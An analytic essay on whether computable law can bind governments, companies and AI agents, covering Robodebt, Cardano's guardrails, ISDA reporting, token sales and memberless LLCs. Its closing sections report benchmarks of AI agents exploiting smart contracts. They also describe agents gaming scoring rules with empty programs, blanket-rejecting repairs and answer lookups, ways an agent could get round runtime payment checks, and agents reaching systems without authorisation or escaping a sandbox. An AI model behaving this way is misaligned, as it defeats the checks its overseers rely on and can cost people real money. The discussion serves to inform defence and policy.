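The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced a series of legal warnings. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention the problem. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, although an appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling, and it kept using the method on everyone else.

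In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion in September 2019. That November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone and conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized.

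By then the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government promised refunds in 2020, paid A$112 million in the settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

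### Would publishing the code have stopped it?

The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. If the department had done this in 2015, a welfare lawyer could have checked the rule that divided a yearly total by 26 against the law before the first letter went out. That might have led to a court case a year or two earlier.

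But by early 2017, journalists and welfare groups had described how the averaging worked, and Carney had begun to rule against it. The scheme continued for more than two years after that. Outsiders had neither the department's legal advice nor a ruling that it felt obliged to apply to every similar case. Rerunning the program would not have helped the woman in the example, because the same average would have produced the same $5,850.

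Code laid out like the statute would have made the fault easier to see. Someone encoding Robodebt in Catala would have found no paragraph of the law to put the averaging under. The program would also have stopped without the woman's earnings for each fortnight, which the department guessed. Even if the department's formula for reducing the benefit was correct, a mathematical proof of it would not have prevented any of the false debts.

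Publishing source code can therefore help constrain officials, but only if somebody can act on what it reveals. A rule suspending all similar debts after the government lost in a tribunal, until a higher court decided the legal question, would probably have helped Robodebt's victims more than publishing the code. It would also delay the recovery of some real debts whenever a tribunal got the law wrong.

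### Does code freeze the law?

Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that coded rules weaken people's ability to challenge the state even when nobody makes a mistake. When law is written in words, a legislature enacts a rule, an agency interprets it in a particular case, and a court makes the final decision if that interpretation is disputed. Because the words can be read in more than one way, the agency has to give reasons for its interpretation. A programmer has to choose an interpretation before any case arises. If the program then acts by itself, enactment, interpretation and application happen in "one stroke".

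Suppose a ministry writes a program to pay child benefit when almost all children live at one address. The program counts each child in the household where she is registered. Years later, many separated parents have their children on alternate weeks. A court could interpret "household" to include both homes, but the program will keep paying one parent until somebody rewrites it, an effect Hildebrandt calls freezing the future and scaling the past.

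Programmers could add a rule for shared care, but Hildebrandt expects such additions will always lag behind events, because nobody can list unforeseen circumstances in advance. A vague word can cover such circumstances without an amendment. She also worries that people will have to describe their lives in categories that do not fit, and appeal only on grounds that the system can process. If they sue in large numbers instead, the legislature may restrict their right to do so, and the state could then apply an arbitrary rule consistently.

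Supporters of law as code can reply that agencies already use programs, most of which nobody outside the agencies can read. This is a good reason to publish the code, but it doesn't answer Hildebrandt's concern about letting the code act on its own.

A written statute can also freeze the law. If it sets an income limit of 2,000, inflation may make that limit far too low, but neither a judge nor a program can treat it as 3,000. Once the legislature has agreed to a new figure, changing it in a program takes minutes. Hildebrandt's objection is therefore weak for rules that only involve arithmetic, and much stronger for rules that depend on words such as "household" or "hardship".

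Another reply is that the text still prevails, as the OECD's definition requires, so anyone can take a disputed reading to court. Robodebt is a reason not to rely too heavily on this. The Australian statute was binding throughout, and some people appealed and won, but their victories changed nothing for anyone else. Robodebt also gives Hildebrandt's critics an argument, because the rule about fortnights was clear, and a program that followed it faithfully would have treated people better than the officials did.

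Hildebrandt wants designers of such systems to begin with the protections that people might lose and build those in. She calls this legal protection by design, and she does not propose banning the systems. At a minimum, people could appeal against an automated decision to an independent court, and the agency would have to explain the program's logic and, separately, justify the decision in law. The Australian department could easily have explained that it divided a yearly income by 26. To justify the debt, it would have had to name the provision that allowed this, and its own lawyers had advised that averaging did not fit the law.

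### Constitutions in code

In all these systems the government still controls the program. Proposals for a "smart constitution" would use code to constrain the government itself. A single smart contract would take precedence over the state's other programs and check official acts before they took effect. It could hold the treasury and pay out only what the legislature had approved, or reject a decree that lacked a required signature. It could also revoke an official's keys on the day their term ended. The idea remains theoretical for states.

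Cardano, a blockchain whose currency is called ada, has a written constitution that its users approved in February 2025. It covers the network's technical settings and a shared treasury of ada. Representatives vote on proposals with the ada that other holders have delegated to them, and the operators who produce the blocks also vote on some matters.

A program called the guardrails script automatically checks some of the constitution's limits, known as guardrails. One guardrail requires the block size setting, which determines how many transactions the network can process at a time, to stay between 24,576 and 122,880 bytes. If someone proposes 200,000, the script fails and the network rejects the proposal before anyone can vote on it. These rejections are hard to count because computers on the network normally discard faulty proposals instead of recording them.

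Another guardrail forbids lowering the block size limit except in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to security. Suppose the limit is 90,112 bytes and someone proposes 80,000. The script accepts the proposal because the number is within the allowed range, and it cannot test whether the circumstances are exceptional. A constitutional committee decides that, and also considers whether payments from the treasury respect the constitution. At least two-thirds of the committee must approve a proposal. The committee cannot pass a proposal by itself, but it can block one, and members who vote against it must say which part of the constitution it breaks.

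This division of work is sensible because the script applies the numbers and people apply the vague words. The script can block even a large majority of voters, but only until they change it. Replacing the constitution or the script takes 75% of the representatives' votes and the committee's approval. If the committee refuses, voters can remove it without its consent and elect a new one.

The operators have a more basic power, because they choose which software to run. In November 2025 a malformed transaction split Cardano's record into two branches. The operators reunited it by installing corrected software, without first holding a vote under the constitution. There was little reason to object to that repair, but operators who agreed to remove a guardrail could use the same method.

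### From a blockchain to a state

Cardano's guardrails work because everything they govern is inside the network. The block size is a setting in the software, and the treasury exists only as entries in the network's record. A state's most dangerous powers are outside any such record. A script could reject a payment to the army, but it could not keep soldiers in their barracks or release a journalist from prison.

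Even a limit on spending would be hard to enforce. Suppose a smart constitution holds a country's tax revenue and caps spending at 100 billion a year, and the government wants to spend 120 billion. Without changing the code, it could borrow the other 20 billion by selling ordinary bonds, order the central bank to create the money, or tell taxpayers to pay into a different account.

The government could also threaten to imprison any of the computers' operators within its borders who refuse to install software that raises the cap. Ethereum's miners had to be persuaded to make an exception for The DAO's money, but a government can use its police to force operators to comply. It could prove its good faith by choosing operators in other countries, but foreign governments could then pressure them, and a country at war would be very unlikely to let outsiders decide whether it could pay its army.

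An emergency exception would reduce that danger, but somebody would have to declare the emergency. If the government can declare one alone, it can lift the cap whenever it likes. Requiring a court or an opposition party to agree makes the cap stronger, but the country may have to wait for their agreement during a flood or an invasion.

Like code, a written constitution cannot physically stop a soldier. It works when enough judges, officials and soldiers refuse to go along with a breach, and code can make refusal easier for some of them. Suppose software blocks large payments unless the finance ministry, parliament and the national audit office all sign. In an ordinary system, an auditor who sees an illegal payment has to object after the money has gone, and may lose her job for it. In this system, the payment fails unless she signs. A minister could still threaten or replace her, but he would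 have to do it before he got the money, and more people would be likely to notice.

Code can bind a city or a ministry more firmly than a national government, because neither can print money or order a blockchain's operators to change their software. A national government could put a school grant of 5 million into a smart contract that pays only for work on the city's schools, once an independent auditor has approved each bill. The city could not spend the grant on a stadium, but it could cut its own school spending by 5 million and build the stadium with that money.

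## Can computable law constrain a corporation?

A company should be easier to bind than a national government, because it cannot change the law or send police to a validator's office. But it keeps its own books and runs its own software, so outsiders depend on it for the facts. So far, companies have used computable law mainly to write reports to regulators. Shared code has made those reports more uniform and, according to the companies, cheaper to produce, but the code does not restrict what a company can do.

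### From a rule to a filing

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Many countries require banks to report their derivative trades, and each bank used to interpret the rules and program its reports separately. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, now offers shared reporting code called Digital Regulatory Reporting.

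Suppose a rule requires banks to report each interest rate swap's "notional amount," the sum on which the two sides calculate their payments. One swap has a notional amount of $100 million that falls to $80 million after a year. The rule does not specify which figure to report, so one bank might report $100 million and another $80 million.

ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* explains how the shared code avoids this. An industry committee first agrees on an interpretation, which in this example might be the amount in force on the day of the report. Programmers then code it using the Common Domain Model, a standard way of describing trades. Each bank converts its trade records into that format, and the code produces a message reporting 100 in the first year and 80 afterwards. The bank sends the message to a trade repository, a company that collects such reports for regulators.

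In a report written with the consultancy Capgemini, ISDA (2025) named four users: JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, Banque Pictet and the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation. Another 15 firms were running trials. The French bank Natixis CIB adopted the code in April 2026, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA's Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026). By then the code covered eight sets of rules, and ISDA planned to cover 14.

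Users told ISDA that their running costs had fallen by up to 50%. One firm reused 92% of its existing code for Canada's new rules. These figures come from a trade body promoting its own product and from early adopters, who probably had the most to gain.

ISDA also reports that trade repositories acknowledged 100% of one bank's messages under Singapore's rules and 98.2% of another's under the EU's. An acknowledgement shows the repository accepted the message, but the figures in it may still be false. If a trader hides a swap from the bank's records, the code can't report it. Each firm had to write its own logic for deciding which trades and which of its companies fall under the rules, and a mistake in that logic could leave thousands of trades unreported.

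The other weakness is that the companies bound by the rules decide together what the rules mean. If the committee chose the wrong notional amount, every user would file the same wrong figure, and a regulator comparing banks would see nothing unusual. But the regulator can read one shared interpretation much more easily than dozens of private ones, and a single correction fixes everyone's reports. In October 2026 ISDA launched a tool that lets users look up any field in a report and see why the code fills it in as it does. In its request for bids, ISDA wanted the tool to use AI to find the reasons in the minutes of the committee's meetings.

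Public bodies are becoming more involved. The Ontario Securities Commission is reviewing ISDA's code for the Canadian rules and working with ISDA to code the next changes. In South Africa, Strate, the only licensed trade repository, plans to publish the reporting rules as code before reporting begins, which ISDA says no one has done before.

### What the British pilots found

Britain's financial regulators had tested a more ambitious version in 2018 and 2019, with seven banks. In their design, the regulator would publish its reporting rules as code, and a central body would run the code on data from each firm. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, written by the project team and published in January 2020, estimated what a large firm would save on mortgage reporting:

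| Yearly cost to a large firm | Current | With coded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the rules | £170,000 | £60,000 |
| Preparing data | £320,000 | £330,000 |
| Producing reports | £440,000 | £220,000 |
| Sending reports and answering queries | £210,000 | £140,000 |
| Share of the central body | £0 | £361,000 |
| Total, as published (rounded) | £1,140,000 | £1,118,000 |

The firm would save a third of its own costs, but paying for the central body would reduce the saving to 2%. After ten years, it would still be £457,000 short of recovering the system's setup cost.

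Coding the rules removes much of the work of interpreting them, but interpretation was only about 15% of the cost. Firms spent twice as much on preparing data, often because they had to extract it from several old systems, and publishing the rules as code would not help with that.

The result improved a lot under other assumptions. If the central body could reuse existing standards, the firm would recover its costs by the third year. If the system also covered two other areas of reporting with similar costs, recovering them would take seven years. These rough estimates come from a handful of firms and leave out much of the cost of technology and all of the regulators' costs.

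Still, they help explain why derivatives came first. The industry already had common data standards, and the British firms surveyed reported their derivatives to an average of seven jurisdictions, so they could reuse much of the code. The team found accounting data less suitable, because some definitions cannot be coded unambiguously and staff often adjust the totals by hand.

### What 50 token sellers promised

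A smart contract could stop a company from breaking a promise to investors, whereas a bank's report describes what the bank has already done. In 2017 many new ventures raised money by selling digital tokens, and some said that code would guarantee their promises. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the code did so.

They compared the contracts, "white papers" (documents describing a project to investors) and other disclosures for the 50 token sales that raised the most money that year with the code. They looked at promises about how many tokens would exist, whether the issuer would destroy some, how long insiders had to wait for theirs, and whether anyone could change the terms.

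Issuers often had not put these promises into their code. Some had also kept the power to change the tokens' rights without telling investors in plain language that they had done so, as Hoffman explained in Fierce Sensors' *Legal Beagles Find Cryptocurrency Market More Centralized Than Believed*.

The simple token contract used earlier to illustrate formal verification has this gap. Its "mint" function lets the issuer create any number of tokens. Suppose the issuer promises that there will never be more than 100, and an investor buys ten of them for a 10% share. If the issuer mints another 100 for himself, her share falls to 5%. The balances still add up to the supply, so the proof about the contract still holds. One more line would enforce the promise:

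```
fail unless supply + x is at most 100
```

A programmer could notice in a minute that this line is missing, but most investors cannot read code. These 50 sales raised more than any others that year, so the gaps evidently did not deter buyers. Publishing the code protects investors only if someone who understands it tells them what it permits.

The study compares promises with code, so it does not show how many issuers broke their word. An issuer might keep a promise even if the code doesn't enforce it, because it wants to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit. The sample also comes from the largest sales in a boom year, and later issuers may have been more careful. But investors who thought the code made trust unnecessary often still depended on the issuer to keep its promises.

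### Should AI regulation wait for automated compliance?

Cheaper compliance can change which rules are worth having. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Such systems could work from rules in ordinary English, so nobody would need to translate the rules into code first.

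Suppose a proposed law would make 100 AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and file a report, preventing an estimated $30 million of harm a year. Each developer would spend $400,000 a year on staff and lose $100,000 by releasing its products later, so the law would cost $50 million a year, more than the harm it prevents. If AI cut the staff cost by 80%, each developer would pay $80,000 and still lose $100,000 from the delay. The total would fall to $18 million, and the law would be worth passing.

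The saving would matter most to small companies, because a $500,000 cost could ruin a start-up but a large competitor would hardly notice it. The delay has the same opportunity cost for both, and O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge in Lawfare, a website about law and security, that automation may not reduce such costs.

They propose that legislatures pass laws now with "automatability triggers", so that the duties begin only once AI tools can automate compliance. In the example, the duties might begin once an agency finds that a tool on the market can do the testing and reporting for less than $100,000. The legislature would not have to guess when that will happen, and developers would not face the full $50 million cost in the meantime.

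In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) go further and argue that traditional methods cannot make AI systems comply at the necessary speed and scale. They want algorithms to steer a system towards compliance throughout its life. If they are right, it makes little sense to start such a duty before the tools exist.

A trigger could be manipulated, though, because the companies that would have to obey the law are also among those best able to build the tools that bring it into force. A developer that wanted to postpone its duties could keep a good compliance tool to itself, or argue that the tools on sale make too many mistakes. A company selling such tools would have the opposite incentive and might tune its product to pass the agency's test. An independent body could run the test on cases that neither company had seen, but somebody would still have to decide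 how many errors are acceptable.

Waiting could also be dangerous. AI systems may become able to cause serious harm before they can reliably write safety reports, and the law would not apply in the meantime. The legislature could set a final date, such as 2030, for the law to start even if no tool is ready. This would limit the delay, but developers might then have to pay the costs that the trigger was meant to spare them.

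A trigger could also affect which rules legislators choose. Software can easily check whether a developer filed a 40-page safety report, but not whether the developer took reasonable care. Legislators who want a law to take effect soon might therefore require the report and leave out the duty of care. Developers could then use AI to produce long, polished reports at almost no cost, and the regulator would have to work out which ones described real tests.

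For these reasons, a trigger suits routine paperwork, where a late start does little harm. It is a poor choice for a rule against rare disasters, because one disaster during the wait could cost more than years of expensive compliance.

### Companies with no human in charge

When software helps a company obey the law, people who can be sued or dismissed still run the company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) argued that software could run a company with no people behind it. Bitcoin already let a program hold and spend money without a bank account. A limited liability company, or LLC, could also let the program own property and sign contracts.

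An LLC is a flexible form of American company. Its owners are called members, and they set most of its rules in an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program determines.
3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She leaves, so the company has no members.

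The second step is the most important. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, points out that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the state of an algorithm. If the program's output is "rent the warehouse", the agreement makes that the company's decision. The program does not need legal personhood, because the company already has it.

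The last step is the most vulnerable, because a state's law may dissolve a company that has no members. Bayern's alternative is to set up two LLCs with the same operating agreement and make each a member of the other. When the founder leaves both, each company still has the other as its member, but neither has a human member.

The main reply is that courts would not allow this. A judge could hold that legislators never intended an LLC to exist without people, or treat the founder as still responsible. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects this reply. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern compares a company with no members to one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so have no power in practice. If the second company is valid, he sees little reason to reject the first. He adds that a company formed under one state's law can generally operate in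 others, so a single permissive state would be enough.

He shows that it would be hard to draw a clear line between the two companies, but judges often distinguish cases without one. He thinks only an overhaul of business law could prevent such companies. A smaller change might help, such as requiring every company to have at least one human director, as British law already does. The director could approve whatever the program proposes, but a court would at least have someone to punish.

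In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki accepts that software can lawfully control an LLC and most other types of company around the world, and this alarms him. He expects criminals and terrorists to benefit first. A program could use a company's identity to trade and build up wealth without revealing that no human was in charge. If one country tightened its rules, the company could quickly move to another. LoPucki wrote that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

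That is a lot to conclude from a loophole in company law. Criminals already hide behind shell companies, and a program would still need customers, suppliers and computers, all of which the police can investigate. But the threat of prison would be a weaker deterrent if no human ran the company. Suppose a company run by a program has $1 million, causes $3 million of damage, and moves its money to a second company abroad before the victims can sue. A human manager who did that could go to prison, but a court could only try to shut the program down and recover whatever money it found. Wyoming's law on DAOs already allows management by algorithm. A register linking each AI agent to a responsible person would make that person easier to find.

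### Which duties suit code?

Code is best at enforcing payments, provided the company locks up the money in advance, as the roofing contractor did with his bond. It also works well for limits on quantities the program can measure itself, so a smart contract can easily stop a company from withdrawing more than $1 million a day from its own account. A ban on dividends while debts exceed four times earnings is harder to enforce, because the company calculates its own earnings. With debts of $410 million and earnings of $100 million, the ratio is 4.1 and the code blocks the dividend. If the accountants then treat $5 million of software costs as an investment instead of an expense, earnings rise to $105 million, the ratio falls to 3.9 and the dividend goes through. The lenders would need an independent auditor to supply the earnings figure.

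Reporting rules work well as code when the law defines each entry precisely and the data already exist, which is why derivatives reporting has made progress. The code can make a bank's reports complete and consistent with its records, but inspectors still have to check the records themselves.

Company directors' duties, such as the duty to take care over decisions, are much harder to code. Software could block a $100 million takeover until every director had opened the adviser's report and a week had passed, but it could not check whether they had studied the report or thought about the price.

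Directors must also be loyal to the company. A program could reject payments to any firm on a list of the directors' business interests. But a director who wanted to send a contract to her brother's firm could leave the firm off the list. If she listed it and it offered the best price, the program would block a contract that might be good for the company.

A requirement to be honest is difficult to write as code because a true statement can mislead. A company might correctly report that sales rose by 20% but not mention that its largest customer has just cancelled next year's orders. A program could check the 20% against the accounts and find nothing wrong, while a court could ask what the directors knew about the cancellation and why they left it out.

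## Do coded constraints hold against capable AI?

AI agents can exploit many faulty smart contracts, at least in simulation. A contract without a fault is as hard for a capable AI to break as for a person, but it controls only what passes through it. The AI could still give it false information, trick the people who hold its keys, or take the forbidden action without going through the contract.

### Simulated thefts

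In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test of how well AI agents can steal from smart contracts. They worked in research programmes run by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and made a private copy of the blockchain for each. An agent got the contract's code, a million units of the blockchain's currency and an hour to increase that balance.

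Ten AI models had up to eight tries at exploiting each of 405 smart contracts. Together they exploited 207 (51%) and took $550 million in simulated money.

Because the models could have read about many of these thefts in their training data, the researchers looked separately at thefts that took place after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the contracts hit in these later thefts, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum. On one of them, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, so two models that exploit the same contract can do very different amounts of damage.

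Anthropic repeated the test in May 2026 with contracts from 12 newer thefts. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. The company tested its own models on a small sample, again with up to eight tries per contract. It estimates that its recent models' simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months, but one or two rich contracts can dominate such a total, so I would not extrapolate from it.

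Thieves had already found a fault in each of these contracts. Exploiting them therefore takes some skill but doesn't show how common such faults are in other contracts. Stealing is also easier in a simulation, where no validator freezes the money and no rival thief takes it first.

### Contracts with no known fault

Xiao and colleagues' second experiment, which prompted Schneier's remark about smart contracts, comes closer to measuring how many contracts can be exploited. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 examined each of 2,849 token contracts once. All the contracts had published code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available to trade.

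The AI agents found two faults, about one per 1,400 contracts, but may have missed others. Four days after they found one, a thief independently used it to take about $1,000. A friendly hacker rescued the money exposed by the other.

In the same experiment, searching with GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $1,738 for each fault it found. The average simulated theft brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109. Such a small profit would attract few thieves, but the amount of text a Claude model had to process for a successful attack fell by about two-thirds in six months. If the cost of the search fell by the same proportion, the average profit would be about $1,270.

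The amount taken depended mainly on how much money the contract held. The same kind of mistake in a government treasury's code could therefore be worth millions, although more people would probably have checked that code.

### Why the scores disagree

*Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test that OpenAI built with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investor. It uses 117 serious faults in smart contracts, most of them from public competitions in which auditors look for mistakes in code. AI agents have to find the faults, repair them without breaking the contract, or exploit them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% at exploiting them, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%.

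The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of the data and concluded that at least four of the "high severity" faults cannot be exploited. One supposedly lets a trader cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the contract erases the order's owner after the first cancellation, so the second fails. OpenZeppelin also thinks the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. It sells audits, so it competes with AI auditors, but any programmer can check its claims about the faults against the code.

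Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts that took place after the release of every model they tested, so that the thefts would not be in the models' training data. The best agent identified the fault in 13 of its 20 graded cases. Five agents then tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with six hours for each, and all 110 attempts failed.

That is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's 12 out of 12. Timing partly explains the gap, since Peng, Wu and Zhou finished their experiments in early March 2026 and did not test Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.5 and other older models had also exploited more than half of the newer contracts in SCONE-bench. The SCONE-bench agents started with a million units of currency and had several tries, whereas Peng, Wu and Zhou's agents had to assemble the tokens for an attack themselves. The thefts also differed.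 Nobody can say how much each difference matters without running the same models on both sets.

A smaller test shows how much the set-up can affect the results. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, two engineers at the cryptocurrency investment firm a16z crypto tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 20 past thefts that involved manipulated prices. It succeeded in ten. The engineers then discovered that it had been looking up the real thief's transaction, and once they cut off that access it succeeded in only two. Guidance based on the 20 thefts raised this to 14. When the agent failed, it had still identified the fault, but it could not assemble the steps of the attack or wrongly decided that the attack would be unprofitable.

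*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 541 past thefts, using copies of the real blockchains. On a sample of 200, an agent running GPT-5.5 took an average of 43.7% of what the real thief had taken. It took $57.4 million in total, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The researchers told the agents which function contained the fault, so these results measure how well agents can exploit a fault once somebody has found it.

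Copying explains some, but not all, of the success in such tests. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered contracts so that the original fault remained but the published attack no longer worked. They gave agents the public answers for the original contracts, and the alterations reduced the agents' success by an average of 10.9 percentage points across finding, exploiting and repairing faults.

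Developers have since released more capable models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests. The tests it names mostly involve ordinary software, such as web browsers, so they do not measure how much better the model would be at stealing from smart contracts. But these results make it unwise to assume that AI models will keep failing as they did in early 2026.

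### Was AI behind the thefts of April 2026?

Thieves took almost $600 million from Drift and KelpDAO in April 2026. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at the blockchain forensics firm TRM Labs, said he "highly" suspected that North Korean hackers had used AI to engineer both thefts (Bloomberg, *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*).

Researchers told Bloomberg that they infer whether hackers used AI from the sophistication of an attack, the methods, and how hard it would have been to identify the target. They also pointed to the number of thefts from decentralised finance, which almost doubled from March to a record in April. Bloomberg reported no evidence that the hackers had access to Mythos.

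The sophistication of the thefts is weak evidence of AI use, because skilled people also plan elaborate thefts. The jump in small thefts is more suggestive, since cheap automated searches would produce that pattern, but it covers only one month, and thieves copying each other could also explain it. Several of the people Bloomberg interviewed work for companies that sell protection against hackers.

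Drift's attackers deceived people and KelpDAO's deceived a verifier, but SCONE-bench leaves out deception and stolen keys. Its scores therefore cannot show whether an AI could have carried out either of these big thefts, and a perfect score for defenders on the same contracts would not have prevented the theft from Drift.

### Can defenders use the same tools?

A developer can run the same agents on a contract before deploying it, for a few dollars. The best scores in each test were:

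| Test | Exploiting | Finding faults | Repairing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, as first published | 72% | 45.6% | 41.5% |
| Peng, Wu and Zhou's 22 thefts | 0% | 65% | Not tested |
| CyberChainBench | 43.7% | 37.5% | 23.4% |

The EVMbench figures come from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* and differ slightly from OpenAI's later ones. The columns measure different tasks, so the gaps between them do not measure any lead attackers may have.

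Defenders have a harder job than thieves because they have to find every fault, while a thief needs only one. Suppose a contract has three serious faults and an agent has a 65% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, it finds all three only 27% of the time. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped searching after finding one fault.

Repairs have to keep the contract useful as well as safe. In CyberChainBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs also let ordinary users' transactions through. Most of the others blocked the attacker by blocking everyone's transactions. Many contracts cannot be repaired at all because they lack an upgradeable proxy, which only 153 of the 541 contracts in the collection used.

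Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, collected 83 sets of written guidance for AI auditors, which raised GPT-5.5's detection score on EVMbench by 22.8%. Peng, Wu and Zhou recommend using agents for a first pass over the code and leaving the faults specific to each project to human auditors. One of the three works for a security firm, but the advice fits their results, in which all or nearly all of the agents caught six of the 22 faults and all of them missed four others.

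An alarm that spots a theft in progress would be another defence, especially if someone could then pause the contract. *TxBench* (2026) tested whether four language models without special training could pick out attacks from records of 193 transactions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, caught 51% of the thefts that exploited faulty code. No model caught any of the 14 thefts that used a compromised key, since most looked like ordinary payments.

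A withdrawal limit applies to every payment, so it can slow a theft that no one has detected. If a contract holding $10 million pays out at most $100,000 a day, a thief who steals its key can take only $100,000 on the first day, which gives users time to notice. According to Bloomberg, one investor called for more such limits after the April thefts. A limit would also delay large payments to honest users, and it fails if the thief can remove it, as Drift's attackers did.

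Small contracts with formal proofs should do better than most of the contracts in these tests. One of the two new faults that Xiao and colleagues' agents found was in a function that should only have given users an estimate but also increased their balances. The other let anyone collect fees meant for somebody else. A specification would rule out both faults if it required that only a transfer or an authorised issue of tokens may change a balance, and that only the named recipient may collect the fees. An attempt to prove that the contracts met these requirements would have failed and exposed the faults.

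Consider what this means for the roofing bond. The contractor would cheat if his gain G was more than the cheaper of two costs, the average loss of his bond (pD) and the cost of corrupting the surveyor (B). Faulty code gives him another way out, which is to attack the contract and take back his bond. If that costs F, breach pays when:

G > min(pD, B, F)

When the gain is 6,000 and F is 1,738, cheating is worthwhile no matter how large the bond is or how honest the surveyor is. A proof that the contract releases the bond only on the agreed terms removes this option, even for a more capable AI, as long as the compiler and the blockchain also work properly.

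This argument rests on how proofs work, not on measurement. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between a contract's complexity and the sum an attacker could take. But every contract they compared had a fault, so the finding does not show whether simple contracts have fewer faults.

Language models can also help write the specifications. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that a tool called PropertyGPT found 12 previously unknown faults in smart contracts by generating properties for formal checking.

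### Following the wording of a rule

The tests also provide some accidental evidence about how agents treat coded rules, because a scoring program is one. An early version of CyberChainBench gave partial credit for an attack program that compiled, meaning it could be translated into runnable form. Agents collected the credit by submitting empty programs. When the researchers rewarded repairs that blocked the attack, agents wrote repairs that rejected every transaction.

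The agent in a16z crypto's test did something similar when it looked up the real theft. This broke no instruction, but it defeated the purpose of the test. Cutting off the agent's access helped, and telling it what the test was for might have helped too.

Huang and colleagues corrected their scoring by requiring each attack to make a real profit and checking that ordinary transactions still worked after each repair. They could make these corrections because they noticed the empty programs and nobody had lost anything. A ministry or company may not discover a gap in its rule until an agent has exploited it to spend real money.

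A runtime check, which tests each proposed action before it takes effect, does not depend on the agent's willingness to obey. But it has to be exact. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and ten of them break its instructions. A check that catches 95% of those ten still lets one through every two days on average.

This assumes that the agent makes mistakes at random. An agent determined to make a particular payment could rephrase the request each time the check blocks it. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the agent has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. The risk is greatest when the check relies on judgement, for instance when a language model decides whether a payment looks suspicious. Rephrasing the request does not change the result of a check that compares the amount with a $1,000 ceiling.

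### Rules that govern one channel

SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in 2026 developers' own AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation. Even a perfect rule on one channel may therefore fail to contain an agent that can reach other channels.

Suppose a company forbids its purchasing agent to pay new suppliers and adds a runtime check to the payment tool that compares each payee with a list of approved suppliers. If the agent can edit the list, it could add a new supplier. It could also ask an approved supplier to pay the new one and send the company a larger bill, or email someone in accounts to request the payment. In each case, the new supplier would get the money even though the check worked as designed.

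The company could also check the agent's emails and its changes to the list, but then it has to anticipate every route. It is safer to give the agent no access at first and add only what the job requires. SC Media's summary of the incidents recommends similar measures, including network isolation, credentials that open only what the agent needs, and monitoring. It warns that instructions in a prompt cannot reliably contain an agent on their own.

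Isolation depends on ordinary software, which can have faults too. ExploitBench, a test described by Cheng and colleagues, uses 41 known faults in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The AI model Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in 21 cases, getting past a barrier designed to contain such attacks. The testers gave it the fix for each fault, which is a large hint. Still, anyone who builds a runtime check has to assume that a capable agent might attack the machine that runs it.

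### What greater capability changes

Greater capability affects the four conditions for binding anyone differently.

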